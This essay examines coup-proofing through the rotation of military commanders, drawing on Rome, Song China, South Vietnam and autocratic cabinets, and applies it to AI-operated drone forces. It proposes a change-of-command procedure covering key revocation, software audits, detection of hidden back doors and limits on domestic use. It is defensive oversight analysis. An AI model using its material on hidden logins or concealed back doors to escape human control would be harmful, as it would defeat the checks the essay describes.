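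After 202 BC the Romans stopped appointing dictators. Their wars were now far away and lasted for years, so the Senate let generals keep their commands for years. The soldiers came to depend on these generals for plunder, and for land after their service. In 88 BC an assembly voted to give Sulla's command in an eastern war to his rival Marius, and Sulla marched on Rome. All but one of his senior officers refused to join him, but the soldiers followed. He became dictator without a time limit in 82 BC and later resigned. While dictator, he banned governors from taking their armies out of their provinces, but one governor did so four years later. In 49 BC, after Julius Caesar had held command in Gaul for about nine years, the Senate told him to give up his army, and he marched on Rome. He became dictator for life in 44 BC, weeks before his murder.

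Rome's time limit on the dictatorship was little help once other offices let men command an army for a decade. Sulla and Caesar also each marched on Rome after someone tried to end their command, so removing a commander can provoke the coup it is supposed to prevent.

### Song China's rotating garrisons

In 960 the Chinese general Zhao Kuangyin led an army out of the capital to meet a reported invasion. At the Chenqiao post station, his troops declared him emperor. He founded the Song dynasty, and he knew from experience that an army could put a popular general on the throne. He and his successors moved garrison troops between the capital and the frontier every few years but left their generals behind, so the soldiers and generals did not get to know each other well.

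No general replaced the Song dynasty in more than three hundred years, although two officers forced an emperor to abdicate for a few weeks in 1129. But rotated officers who hardly knew their soldiers could not train them properly. In the 1070s the reformer Wang Anshi gave many generals permanent units, but invaders from the north still captured the capital in 1127.

Older historians blamed the Song dynasty's defeats partly on its distrust of generals, while more recent ones take a milder view. The effect of rotation is hard to isolate because the Song also used other precautions. Troops around the capital often outnumbered all the frontier forces combined, according to the encyclopedia article *The Military Organization*, and an army of about a million exhausted the state's finances.

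### American tours and terms

A US Army colonel usually commands a brigade for about two years. The term is short mainly because officers need a command to be promoted and there are not enough commands for everyone, but the practice also keeps anyone from becoming entrenched. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the heads of the services have four-year terms by law. The four-star officers who run combatant commands have no fixed term and usually stay for about three years.

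Short tours give commanders little time to gain experience. In Vietnam, American battalion commanders often held their posts for only about six months, and many veterans thought that soldiers had suffered from their officers' inexperience.

Admiral Hyman Rickover is the main American exception to rotation. He ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme for more than thirty years, until 1982. He commanded no fleet, but he understood the reactors better than his superiors did and personally interviewed the officers who would run them. His friends in Congress kept him in uniform long after the usual retirement age. His successors serve eight-year terms. Rickover is a closer precedent than Caesar for the head of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, who may never order a strike but will probably choose the software and train the crews.

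Current American plans contain little about this kind of power. The directive on autonomous weapons and the Senate bills deal mainly with judgment, reviews and records, not with how long a commander serves. The memorandum on the new command promises dedicated careers in robotics. Those careers would build expertise, but they would also create a small group of officers and technicians who have known one another for twenty years. Rotating commanders within that group would separate them less than moving people in and out of it.

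### What research on coups has tested

Political scientists call a ruler's precautions against his own army coup-proofing. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, studied Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria and found five common elements:

- giving critical posts to people with family, ethnic or religious ties to the ruler
- building a second armed force beside the regular army
- running several security agencies that watch the army and one another
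- encouraging technical skill in the regular army
- paying for all this

Most statistical work has looked at counterbalancing, in which a ruler maintains rival security forces, rather than at rotation. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, combined data on security forces in many countries with sixteen case studies. Coups were less likely to succeed where a ruler had rival forces, mainly because some soldiers then had a reason to resist. But rulers with rival forces did not face fewer attempts, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. Counterbalancing can also cause resentment in the army, and it makes an attempt more likely to turn into civil war, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021).

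Other studies partly disagree. *Coup-proofing* (Jin, 2024) cites one that found that the number of ground forces made no clear difference, while the presence of paramilitary forces reduced both coup attempts and successes. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, argues that sophisticated precautions give rulers more time but leave the underlying risk of a coup high.

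We can infer little about drones from De Bruin's result, because a rival force protects a government only if the force's members want to resist. If a general seized parliament with one drone unit, a second would do nothing until its own commander gave an order. The number of independent commanders therefore matters more than the number of units.

### Evidence on rotation itself

There is much less research on rotating commanders. Jin's index of coup-proofing, which covers 76 countries, includes rival forces, civilian ministers, purges and cuts in military spending, but not how long officers stay in command.

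Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, includes rotation among the things that frightened rulers do to their armies. Her main example is South Vietnam, where Presidents Diem and Thieu frequently shuffled commanders so that none could build a following. According to a US Army history she quotes, this also "prevented commanders from gaining the full support of their troops". Competent officers lost their posts, rival chains of command gave conflicting orders, and two-thirds of the combat battalions did no training in the first half of 1969. The 1st Division, which was far from Saigon and close to the enemy, escaped much of this and fought far better.

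Rotating commanders did not protect Diem, whose officers tried to overthrow him in 1960 and succeeded in 1963. We also can't tell how much rotation weakened his army, because many other things were happening at the same time. It is hard to isolate the effect of rotation in Iraq for the same reason. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) shows that Iraq's army fought better late in its war with Iran, after Saddam Hussein changed his policies on promotion, training, command and information together.

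The best data on rotation concern politicians. In *Reshuffles or Dismissals?*, Baturo and Olar (2026) examined the cabinets of autocracies between 1967 and 2020, as well as communist Politburos. In a typical year a dictator dismissed about one in seven of his top officials and moved about as many to other posts. Dictators who relied on moving officials stayed in power longer, while those who relied on dismissals fell sooner. Baturo and Olar argue that an official who keeps moving cannot build a power base but still expects a good job if the regime survives. In Belarus, Alexander Lukashenko had eight chiefs of the security police between 1994 and 2020. Seven moved on to posts such as ambassador, defence minister or head of a state company. When huge protests broke out in 2020, almost nobody at the top deserted him.

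Baturo and Olar controlled for failed coups and other threats, but they caution that their data cannot prove cause and effect. Their findings also concern ministers and may not apply to field commanders.

A 2004 laboratory experiment gives some support for rotating commanders. The economist Klaus Abbink had volunteers play officials and the firms that might bribe them, and found less bribery when he paired them with new partners each round. Corrupt deals need trust, which takes time to build. The same may be true of a commander and a technician who would have to break the rules together, though the players in the experiment risked only a little money.

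### What a departing commander could keep

Drones don't become attached to a commander and would obey the colonel's successor as readily as they obeyed her, so rotation should do less harm to an AI-operated unit than it did to South Vietnam's infantry. It still removes experienced commanders, and in her first months a new one may know just enough about AI to trust it too much, like some of Horowitz and Kahn's participants.

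For the same reason, changing the commander does less good. A departing commander can keep the password to an AI-operated system, whereas a general who leaves an infantry division can't take its soldiers along. In 2008 Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, refused to give his superiors the passwords to the city's main network. The network kept running, but nobody else could administer it for more than a week, until he gave the mayor the passwords from jail. Roger Duronio, an administrator at the financial company UBS, hid destructive code in its systems before resigning in 2002. About ten days after he resigned, the code disabled up to 2,000 of the company's computers.

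| What the colonel could keep | How to end it | What may escape the check |
|---|---|---|
| Logins and signing keys | Cancel them on every console and drone | A drone that was away for repair |
| Settings, such as who receives the video | Compare them with an approved record kept elsewhere | A bad setting that somebody had approved |
| Hidden software | Reinstall the approved version from a clean copy | A flaw in the approved version |
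| Loyal technicians | Move them too, but at a different time | Favours between old friends |
| Contacts at the supplier | Close her account and tell the supplier she has left | An engineer who takes her call anyway |

Technicians should rotate too, but at a different time from the commander. If they all left in the same week, the base would lose everyone who knows the system. But if the technicians never move, each new commander will depend on the same few people, who may end up with more lasting control than any commander.

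### A change of command, step by step

The following procedure is a proposal, which a force would need to try with unarmed drones first. The colonel is leaving after two years.

1. Another unit takes over the defence of the base, and all 50 drones land.
2. An inspector from a different headquarters counts them by serial number.
3. A technician whom neither colonel chose installs the new commander's key and cancels the old one, along with the keys of any staff who are leaving.
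4. The inspector compares the software and settings with the approved record.
5. The outgoing colonel uses her old login to send each drone a harmless order, which it should refuse. Her successor then sends the same order, which it should obey.
6. The inspector signs the result, and the drones get their weapons back.

Suppose the inspector finds 48 drones on the base and one in a repair depot. The remaining drone crashed in the hills in March, and nobody has found it. The drone in the depot must stay switched off until it has the new key. Nobody can update the missing one, so keys should expire, say after 30 days, unless the base renews them. The old colonel could then command the lost drone for a month at most.

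Suppose also that six settings differ from the record. Signed orders explain five, such as a wider patrol area after the base built a new hangar. The sixth sends a copy of the drones' video to an address nobody recognises. It would show the old colonel where the drones are, though it would not let her fire anything. The drones should stay on the ground until somebody explains that setting.

The inspector needs her own equipment to read the drones' memory, because software that hides a second login can also report that everything is normal. If the memory matches the approved version exactly, that shows only that nobody has changed the software, and the approved version could itself contain a back door. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a compiler, the program that turns human-written code into code a machine can run, could add a back door that a careful reviewer would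 miss because it appears nowhere in the written code.

At ten minutes per drone, one team could check 50 drones in a little over eight hours. That is a small price every two years. A force of 5,000 would take the team more than 800 hours, and the inspector might want to check only a sample. But a plotter may need only a few machines. If somebody has tampered with 50 of the 5,000, or 1%, a random sample of 60 would miss all of them about 55% of the time:

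0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55

She would have to check about 300 drones to bring that below 5%. Sampling can reveal a widespread fault but is poor at detecting a small conspiracy, so a unit stationed near the capital should have all its drones checked.

A temporary absence is a simpler test than a change of commander. American bank regulators recommend that employees in sensitive jobs take two consecutive weeks off every year, because many frauds come to light once the person hiding them is away. The colonel could do the same, with her access suspended and her deputy in charge.

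If the colonel's superiors suspect her of planning a coup, most of this procedure comes too late. Sulla still had his army when he learned that he was losing his command. Her superiors should cancel her login before telling her, and the inspector would have to do the test in the fifth step without her.

### The power to appoint

Rotation weakens commanders and gives more power to whoever assigns their posts. In December 1973 Mao Zedong ordered eight of China's eleven regional military commanders to exchange posts. Several had run their regions for more than a decade. The move broke up their local networks and made them even less likely to resist him. Baturo and Olar's results also support this, since they measured the survival of the ruler who did the reshuffling.

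Rotation protects a lawful government from its officers but may do the opposite if the president is the one planning a coup. AI makes this worse because a drone unit would obey a newly appointed loyalist as soon as his login worked, while soldiers in an ordinary army wouldn't know him and may doubt his orders. The ability to cancel a commander's access quickly, which stops a disloyal colonel, would also let a disloyal president replace an honest one within minutes.

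Suppose each available officer has a 10% chance of obeying an order to surround parliament. If the president is stuck with one commander, his chance of success is 10%. If he can dismiss her and try four more officers in turn, the chance that at least one of the five obeys is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

The real figure would be higher, because he would not choose the four at random.

Fixed terms help less when the president can dismiss commanders early. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs has a four-year term but serves at the president's pleasure, and President Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown in February 2025, less than 17 months into his. Shorter terms also give the president more vacancies to fill. If ten bases each have a two-year commander, a new president will have chosen all ten within two years. With staggered six-year terms and no early dismissals, he would have chosen three or four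 in that time. But six years also gives a commander time to surround herself with friends.

Confirmation by a legislature gives people outside the chain of command a say in who commands. The US Senate confirms three- and four-star officers for particular posts. It also confirms promotions to colonel, but not a colonel's assignment to a base, so the Pentagon could put any colonel it liked in charge of a base's drones. Confirmation can also stall. In 2023 Senator Tommy Tuberville held up more than 400 military promotions for months in a dispute over abortion policy, and the Army, the Navy and the Marine Corps all had acting heads for a time.

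Protecting commanders from dismissal is the strongest check on the president, and also the most dangerous. In peacetime the president generally cannot discharge an officer without a court martial or a formal board, but he can relieve an officer of command at any time. Congress limited that power in 1867, when it barred President Andrew Johnson from removing the army's commanding general, Ulysses S. Grant, without the Senate's consent. It repealed the law three years later, and a court today might well find such a law unconstitutional. There are also good reasons to let a president dismiss generals. Harry Truman removed Douglas MacArthur in 1951 because MacArthur kept publicly opposing his policy in the Korean War. If MacArthur had been protected from dismissal, he might have widened that war.

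| Rule | Effect on the commander | Effect on the appointer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Limits how long she can build a following | Small if he can dismiss her early | Short terms create more vacancies |
| Legislative confirmation | Small once she is in the post | He needs outside agreement for each choice | Delays and acting commanders |
| Protection from dismissal | Makes her harder to remove | He cannot keep replacing people until one obeys | Also protects a disloyal or incompetent commander |

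Much of the trouble comes from treating dismissal and replacement as one decision. A president could keep the right to dismiss the commander of an armed drone force immediately, while a permanent successor would need confirmation. Until then, the commander's deputy would take over with narrower authority, enough to defend the base but not to use armed drones at home. The president could then remove a dangerous commander without immediately gaining a more obedient one. The deputy would have to be someone the president had not just appointed, and the drones' software would have to enforce the limits on domestic use, under keys that neither the president nor the deputy could change alone.
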